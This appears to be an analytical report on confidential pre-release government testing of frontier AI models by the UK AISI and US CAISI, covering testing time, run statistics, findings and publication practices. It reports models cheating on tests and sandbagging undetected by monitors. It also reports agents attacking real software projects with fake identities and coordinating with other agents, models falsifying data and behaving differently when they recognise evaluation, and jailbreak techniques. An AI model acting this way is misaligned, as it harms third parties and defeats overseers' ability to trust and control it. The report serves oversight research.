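The best-known evidence on testing time is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously allowed months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that GPT-4 had received six months of testing, while some later testers had less than a week. These accounts all rest on the Financial Times article, so they don't confirm one another. They describe OpenAI's practice in early 2025, which may have changed.

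Company documents show short windows elsewhere. These are the clearest figures on record:

| Model | Time for outside testers | Account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About six months | City AM |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| OpenAI models in early 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | City AM |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | About a week | *Expanding External Access* |
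| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | A week or less, including for AISI | *Expanding External Access* |

More time doesn't always make a test better. The groups that had Gemini 1.5 Pro for weeks could only send it prompts, and Google's published tests for the Gemini 1.5 models didn't include results without safeguards. A week with a version that had reduced safeguards might have taught the groups more about the model's dangerous abilities.

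AISI's three rounds of testing would take a month or more. If AISI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, it could have run many automated tests but probably not the full programme.

AISI tries to save time by preparing before the model arrives. Its staff write the tests, choose how to score them, and draft the report, including the kinds of claims they expect to make. Reviewers can then correct most of the design in advance, so staff can spend the testing period running the tests. Preparing early also makes it harder for staff to change the standard after seeing the results.

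Preparation helps much less if the model does something new. Apollo concluded that it would need a lot of time to develop experiments to assess Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and chose not to give a formal assessment. According to miclchen, the testing window was shorter than the time left before the launch. Apollo's decision was more useful to readers than a hurried clean result would have been, because they could see that the question was still open.

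Little information is available on how long testers had with later models in 2026. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* gave no start date or length for the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a launch without AISI's usual early access, so the institute had no time to test that model before release. NIST's announcement of the American agreements gave no minimum testing period for CAISI.

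Release dates have also become harder to define. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 with a preview period and kept testing its safeguards during it, according to a company statement reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. A gradual release gives testers more time and lets the developer fix a weakness before most people have the model, but early customers use it before the tests are finished.

The order in which governments get access could also affect how much time each one has. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that, under a US executive order from June 2026, the American government would get a voluntary preview before any other "trusted partner". If a developer keeps its release date fixed, testers elsewhere lose each day that only American officials have the model.

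### What a small number of runs can show

The less time testers have, the fewer times they can repeat a task, which matters because models don't do the same thing on every attempt. Suppose a model succeeds at a long simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 runs. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Statisticians usually find this range by ruling out true success rates that would make the result very surprising. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten runs only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. The rates in between form a 95% confidence interval. A model at the bottom of this range is unreliable at hacking, while one at the top succeeds in most attempts, so an attacker who can try again would soon get through.

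More runs narrow the range, but slowly. With 30 successes in 100 runs, it would be about 21% to 40%. Testers would need ten times as many runs to make the range about a third as wide.

Now suppose that they're looking for a failure, such as the model attacking a computer it was told to leave alone, and see none in ten runs. The failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. If it were 26%, the chance of a clean run would be 74%, and the chance of ten clean runs in a row would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. (This calculation puts the whole 5% at one end, because only the upper limit is of interest.)

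The same reasoning gives the number of clean runs that testers need to rule out a rarer failure. For a failure rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. To rule out a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

If each run takes five hours, 3,000 runs take 15,000 hours. To finish in two weeks, the testers would have to keep about 45 copies of the task running day and night. Five hours is realistic, since the model in TRT Haber's report took slightly longer to solve AISI's most advanced cyber test. That attempt cost about $50, so 3,000 runs would cost about $150,000. AISI could afford this for an important question, but it would also need enough capacity on the developer's servers and a reliable way to check 3,000 long records.

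A model that fails one task in 1,000 would fail about 1,000 times a day if customers gave it a million such tasks a day. Public use has an advantage over private testing in revealing rare failures, because customers together run the model far more often than any institute could. But customers may not recognise or report the failures, and some failures will do harm before anyone responds.

Better tools and deeper access can reduce the number of runs needed. AISI has released software that repeats a test while the results are uncertain and stops once they're precise enough. Token probabilities can help when the answer is short. If a model has to answer "yes" or "no", testers can see that "yes" has a probability of 0.1% without repeating the question until it appears. This doesn't work for a five-hour cyberattack, which involves thousands of choices, because no single token probability gives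 the chance of success.

The calculations also assume that the runs are a fair sample of how people will use the model. Three thousand clean runs of one task are weak evidence about a different task, or about what an attacker with a better prompt could do. The results apply only to the version tested. If the developer retrains the model halfway through the fortnight, the testers can't simply combine the runs from before and after. Showing that the two versions behave alike isn't easy either. If a model's success rate rose from 30% to 50% after further training, the testers would need about 93 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level.

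Some uncertainty has nothing to do with the number of runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning traces, and a guide to OpenAI's own software for running the model on coding tasks. It still couldn't reliably estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

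### Narrow questions that short tests can answer

A short test can be adequate if the question is narrow enough. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That was enough to show that someone could defeat the safeguards, because one success proves it. The team could then tell OpenAI how the attack worked and later try it again on the repaired version.

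Many questions also take only seconds to test. The same article describes AISI staff using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. If each attempt took ten seconds, 3,000 attempts run one after another would take just over eight hours. Rare failures are therefore difficult to test for mainly in long tasks, such as cyberattacks and autonomous research, though the newest models are also improving fastest at these.

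Testers can also compare models fairly quickly if they already have older models' results on a fixed set of tasks, because they then need to run only the new model. In April 2026, AISI published its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) reported that Mythos was the first model to solve AISI's cyberattack simulation. One success was enough to show that a model could now do this, but finding out how reliably would take many more runs.

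Limited access is therefore much better for finding problems than for ruling them out. With the access developers have given them, AISI and CAISI can provide useful warnings but cannot give a general assurance that a model is safe.

Developers could match the level of access to the question testers need to answer. The January 2026 taxonomy would accept the lowest level for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. It suggests the deepest level for a model far more capable than its predecessors, or for one whose release depends on the test results.

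## What confidential testing has found and changed

Confidential testing can replace public scrutiny only if testers find the serious hazards and developers act on those findings. Since 2024, testers have made many findings and developers have fixed some of the weaknesses, but there seems to be no documented case of a government institute's finding leading a developer to delay, restrict or cancel a launch.

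### Flaws that developers fixed

NIST said the US institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements under its first agreements with them. The American and British institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI wrote about these tests in November and December 2024. The tests showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model, but the best evidence that testing led to fixes comes from 2025.

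In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the institutes had found in their systems. CAISI had been testing OpenAI's models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities for more than a year. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how this work grew to include ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user. The testers found new kinds of vulnerability in the agent and tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI Partnership Strengthens AI Security Through Joint Red-Teaming* (2025) calls the fixes "rapid".

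The strongest evidence for confidential testing is that government specialists found real weaknesses and the companies fixed them without first revealing them to attackers. NIST (2025) credited "concrete security improvements" at both companies to CAISI's work with AISI. Everyone who vouches for these fixes took part in the arrangement, so the evidence isn't independent. But the findings themselves are credible, because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own products.

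Some of the repairs came after release. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) reported that the institutes found the flaws in "pre-deployment and ongoing testing", so customers may already have been using some of the affected products. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that Britain worked with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used", a phrase that allows for fixes after a product has gone on sale.

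The best safeguards have become much harder to defeat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covered tests of more than 30 systems over two years. It compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get certain kinds of malicious request past the newer one. The time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's reports to developers may have contributed to this, but developers were also improving their safeguards on their own, and nobody has separated the two effects.

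Several hours is still not long for a determined attacker. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Repairs have therefore made the models harder to attack, but not secure.

Some findings have no simple fix because they concern what a model knows. In one AISI study, people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who had help from frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A developer can restrict who gets such help, but the same knowledge is useful to legitimate biologists.

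### Simulated cyberattacks in 2026

In 2026, AISI tested models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in April, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

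In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. AISI then used a harder range, "Zero Energy", and published the results on 1 December.

| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
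| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Newer Mythos checkpoint (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Newer Mythos checkpoint (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two versions had been equally capable, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because every earlier model had failed that test.

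These figures may also understate what the models could do. AISI capped each attempt on its April and May ranges at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. In a later study, AISI found that raising such limits changes models' measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A tester with a small computing budget could therefore miss a hazard that a better-funded attacker would find.

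AISI had early access to Mythos, and its standard practice in cyber tests was to have the developer switch off its misuse filters. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* also reports AISI's warning that its simulated networks might be easier targets than real ones.

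Zero Energy was meant to answer that objection. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has no planted route for an attacker. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

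The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. AISI told them to obtain a scrambled copy of an administrator's password from the research department and gave them no further guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

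Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate was at least about 78%. But this rate applies only to the test conditions, in which OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The test therefore shows what the models could do from partway inside a network, but not whether they could have broken in from outside.

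The test was conservative in other respects. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A human expert steering the model might have got further. The NCSC thought the range was probably better defended than many real company networks, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

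AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but published the result after both that model and the older GPT-6 Astra were out. GPT-6 Astra had by then been available for almost three months, and OpenAI had already classed it as "Critical", its term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Zero Energy provided independent evidence of a danger that OpenAI had already declared in the older model.

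The findings did have consequences outside OpenAI. The NCSC told organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of their cyber risks done in 2025 or earlier as outdated. Defenders could act on this advice without waiting for OpenAI to change anything, though they would have had more time to prepare if the NCSC had given it before the release.

### Actions nobody asked for

A high score in a hacking test is less informative if the model cheated. AISI defines cheating as taking any shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. It ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each, and all five cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the web for answers and others attacked systems that weren't the target.

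AISI couldn't rely on the models to report cheating. When asked afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention cheating. AISI's staff review published results by hand, and the institute said no cheating had yet escaped that review. This is only partly reassuring, because AISI can't count cheating its reviewers missed.

In one run, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, and AISI tightened its controls. AISI published these findings on 21 July 2026, four days before a much more serious incident began.

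AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, with 122 runs across seven models. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 runs, AI agents (models working on a task by themselves) acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

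In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left for them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

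Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's, or about one in five of its 43 runs. The rate might be very different in another test because some agents built on what earlier agents had left behind.

Earlier testing had not prevented this. AISI wrote that it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and it began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Developers' testing had failed too. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. On the day AISI disclosed its incident, a second independent tester reported unsanctioned hacking by OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

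AISI presented the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. This is partly fair, since the public didn't have these models with the filters off and was unlikely to have found the problem first. But the evaluation had no monitoring designed to catch an agent leaving its task. AISI's general security systems detected unusual internet traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff then stopped the runs within about an hour.

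AISI blamed the difficulty of the task, open internet access, and instructions that in some runs wrongly implied there was no permitted solution. OpenAI pointed out that the instructions had named several systems as out of bounds, but hadn't explained how the agents could use the internet. But in some runs, agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly and still went outside its scope.

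Setup errors affected the cheating study, the July runs and Zero Energy. Outsiders know to allow for these errors because AISI disclosed them. If it had reported only the scores, even experts would have been unlikely to spot them.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI quickly turned this kind of failure into a new test. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking tasks where previous attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. This time, other language models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it couldn't reach any real system.

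OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, included AISI's results. Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%), including attacks on outside software projects. When AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, this fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The drop supports AISI's view that vague instructions contributed to the July incident. But clearer instructions didn't eliminate the problem, and even a low rate matters for a model with very many users.

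OpenAI's own tests had made Astra look safer. In one of them, the company placed a decoy system near a hard hacking task to see whether the model would attack the decoy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to stay within its instructions. On 28 September, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra attacked software projects without authorization more often than previous OpenAI models did.

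Both results could be correct, since a model may leave a nearby decoy alone and still attack a project on the internet. The independent testers asked a different question and got a much less comforting answer, which is a good argument for using them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing AISI's result in its own system card.

AISI examined a second problem before the release. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, which is harder if the model can do more without writing anything down. Without written reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that AISI rated at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the equivalent difficulty was 3.6 minutes. When told to keep its reasoning to a certain form, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

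AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring. It did not have time to complete the longer tests of whether Astra could do so in practice, and that question was still unanswered when the model was released. AISI made no claim about how well the model could be monitored overall.

### Models that recognise a test

In its reasoning, Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of danger if Astra attacked only when it had worked out that the environment was simulated. But a model's belief that it is in a test doesn't make its actions safe. AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

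A model that recognises a test can also look safer than it is. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But when Astra reasoned for as long as it could, it mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about the model's behaviour.

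Making a test look real is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent inside a closed-off test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to seem less capable. In 2025, AISI found that some models could do this when told to, but saw no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. OpenAI later told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

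This makes low scores harder to trust, though it doesn't show that Astra hid its abilities from AISI. Keeping a test confidential doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary use can provide evidence that a test can't. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in a simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The comparison is rough because several different models had done the original work, but it suggests that models show less awareness of evaluation when the task is real.

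### Whether a finding has changed a release

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the summer of 2026. In August, it announced that its preliminary evaluations couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It spent several weeks strengthening protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had also paused some training for two weeks, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI attributed these decisions to its own evaluations and the break-in, and did not cite a finding by AISI or CAISI.

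There seems to be no documented case in which a finding by either institute delayed, restricted or cancelled a release, leaving aside the US government's intervention over Anthropic's models, which raises separate questions about official power. Undocumented cases could exist, since a company might postpone a launch after a confidential warning and give the public another reason, or never announce the original date.

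The institutes may influence models without delaying their release. If testers report a flaw early and the developer fixes it within days, a safer model can still go on sale on schedule. The weaknesses reported in 2025 suited quick repairs, since a company can patch software or adjust a filter without retraining the model.

Astra's attacks on outside projects were a harder problem because they came from the model's own behaviour. OpenAI released Astra with a monitoring system, built from one it already used internally, that can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious unauthorised action. The company warned that the monitor might miss some cases or intervene too late. The system card reported AISI's finding but did not name any change to the release that resulted from it.

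## What the public is told, and the reasons for withholding the rest

The claim that confidential testing can replace public scrutiny has five premises. The last is that the public has grounds to believe the other four, which concern the testers' access, independence, findings and influence. Those grounds can come from what the institutes publish or from what developers publish about government tests. AISI has become much more open since 2024. CAISI seems to have published no full report on an American model since then, and by November 2026 it had stopped publishing assessments altogether.

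### AISI's publications

UK AISI's first test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024), refer to five models from major companies only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Several did as well as people with doctorates on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions written by experts. Several also solved hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even when nobody was trying to get around their safeguards.

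UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) confirms that the five models were already on the market, but users couldn't find out whether their own chatbot was among them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* pointed out that outsiders didn't know whether the institute had tested the latest versions, and quoted a BBC editor who doubted that it had tested OpenAI's new GPT-4o. The colour names prevented any one company from looking worse than its rivals, but they did little to keep attackers away from a weak model, because all five had the same weakness.

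The UK institute named the models in its two joint tests with the US institute in late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mostly combined results from more than 30 systems. In the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK government's science department called the report the institute's first public overview and said it was meant to increase transparency and build trust. The department also wanted to give the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development".

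Combined results show where the technology is heading but are little help in judging a particular release. For example, in a post summarizing its main results, the AI Security Institute wrote that in 2024 it tested, for the first time, "a model" that beat biology PhD holders on the institute's own questions. Readers couldn't tell whose model it was, whether it was on sale, or what the developer did about the result.

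In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) began regularly naming models and publishing detailed results. Its April post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gave the number of attempts, the steps completed and the limit on computation. It also reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On 28 September, AISI published a post titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", which OpenAI probably did not welcome.

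Posts like these are good evidence that the AI Security Institute (AISI) finds serious hazards, and outsiders can use the run counts to work out how uncertain a result is. The posts are weaker evidence that AISI finds most hazards, because nobody outside knows how many tests never led to a post. When AISI wrote about two Chinese models in July 2026, it also cited internal tests from 2025, so it keeps some results to itself, at least for a time. AISI may have published nothing about a model because it didn't test the model, found nothing, or found something it couldn't disclose.

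### CAISI's publications

The American institute's reports on particular models since 2024 have been about Chinese ones. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, counts five between January 2025 and the summer of 2026. They appear to be these:

| Date | Chinese model | American models used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Four, including GPT-5 and Opus 4 |
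| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | "Leading U.S. models" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Not named in the text |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the public is told about a foreign model. The 21-page report covers the model's general abilities, hacking skill, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also gives the company's revenue and stock-market value. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building an attack on known software flaws.

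The report includes the American models mainly for comparison. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off, and published the scores. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, Mythos scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. The scores show that the American models were more dangerous hacking tools than GLM-5.2, but readers can't learn how CAISI judged the risk, what it found in any pre-release tests of the American models, or what it told the developers.

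CAISI reports on Chinese models much more fully than on American ones. One likely reason is that the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without needing the company's permission, but the leading American models are closed, so CAISI needs their developers' help to test them without safeguards. Another reason is that President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate".

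The public reporting also contains some promotion. According to NIST, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the first DeepSeek report made it clear that "American AI dominates". Because CAISI also has to defend American products abroad, people would have reason to distrust it if it published only that conclusion. But it also published the names of its tests, the scores and the settings, so outsiders could repeat at least the public parts and dispute the result, which they can't do for its confidential work on American models.

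The Just Security article describes the opposite imbalance. American developers publish a lot about their own tests, Chinese developers publish very little, and until 2026 AISI had published only on American systems. A government report may therefore add more to public knowledge when it covers a Chinese model, but such a report still leaves Americans relying on developers' own claims about the products most of them use.

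CAISI has never published most of its work. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, repeated the centre's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations by early May 2026. By then, CAISI seems to have published reports from only five tests of particular models: the two joint tests of 2024 and three of Chinese models. That is about one in eight, although the share might be higher if CAISI counts a report on several models as several evaluations.

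Some findings have been held back for reasons unrelated to security. In the Just Security article, a former official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders remained undecided. By contrast, the British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release in July 2026.

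### The halt of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It told the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. One of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models internally. Analysts told the newspaper that CAISI had been able to share its findings because it was a civilian agency, and that the sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies took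 more control. The article gave no example of a CAISI report that had helped an attacker.

Officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The removal kept very little secret, because trade publications such as the one Edwards writes for had already reported the companies' names, the number of evaluations and the use of models with reduced safeguards. But it took away the official text that citizens or members of Congress could have cited to hold the government to its terms.

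The halt wasn't complete. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, but it includes a stock-market figure from 17 July, so someone must have edited it later. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. Both models are Chinese. Officials may have stopped only reports on American models or approved these two as exceptions. The public can't tell which, because the instruction to CAISI is known only from press reports.

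On 26 June, Budd (2026), a US senator, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", though he accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential against foreign attackers. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick for the specific justifications for blocking the reports and removing the documents on the agreements. He wanted answers by 1 September. In their letters, both men dwelt on what CAISI had revealed about Chinese models, and neither specifically asked for the results of pre-release tests on American ones.

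Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship. The 2025 evaluation had found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The GLM-5.2 report had no section on this. The June halt can't explain that omission, because the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, a month before the executive order, had no such section either.

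In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that the White House hadn't responded to specific questions about it. Later that month, the only news item on the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, was still the GLM-5.2 report from July. Some of the centre's work did come out through a private company. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry test it had developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 models.

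### What developers publish about government tests

When an institute can't or won't publish, the public depends on the developer's system card. A card is timelier than most government reports because it usually comes out with the model, when customers are deciding whether to use it. But the developer decides what goes in it.

To judge an account of a government test, readers need to know which version of the model the testers had, how long they had it, what they found, and who wrote the summary. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra was probably the most informative of 2026 on the testers' findings. It gave AISI's counts of malicious actions and disclosed that, at release, AISI hadn't finished testing whether Astra could evade monitoring.

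Readers can sometimes check a card's account of AISI's findings against AISI's own publications. But Transformer noted that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable did not credit CAISI with finding any vulnerabilities. CAISI has published no assessment of these models, and the public has no way to know whether it gave either company a serious warning.

What a test result means can depend on which version of the model was tested and for how long. For example, the low rates of bad behaviour that Apollo Research found in Astra would have looked like good news if Apollo hadn't disclosed how little time it had. If a developer writes in a model's card only that a government institute tested the model before release, readers learn very little, because the institute could have had three days with an early checkpoint or six months with the final one.

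It also matters who writes the public summary, because a developer can summarise a government report without saying anything false and still leave out the most important finding. If the institute is free to publish, it can correct a misleading summary, and the developer knows this when writing the card. AISI published its post about Astra's attacks 25 days after the card. CAISI lost most of its ability to respond in this way when officials halted its public reports. There is no evidence that a company has taken advantage of this, but such evidence would be hard to find.

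Even an accurate card may not tell readers whether the developer should have released the model. Developers usually compare their results with danger thresholds in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them, and companies often said only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. A reader who knew exactly what AISI found could therefore still be unable to tell whether the company had broken its own rules.

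Companies can also choose not to publish safety results at all. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. It could match published safety results to a specific model for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results available by launch. The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* noted that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, the largest of which publish safety documents for some of their major launches.

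### Four reasons for confidentiality

There are good reasons to keep parts of a government test confidential. Publishing could help attackers, reveal trade secrets, make developers less willing to share their models, or ruin the test for future use. But each reason covers only some of the facts about a test:

| Fact | Helps attackers | Reveals trade secrets | Makes developers less willing | Spoils the test |
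|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | No | Only before the model's announcement | Possibly | No |
| How long it lasted | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Which version was tested | No | Only before the model's announcement | Possibly | No |
| Overall verdict | Sometimes, until release or repair | Rarely | Yes, if it is bad | No |
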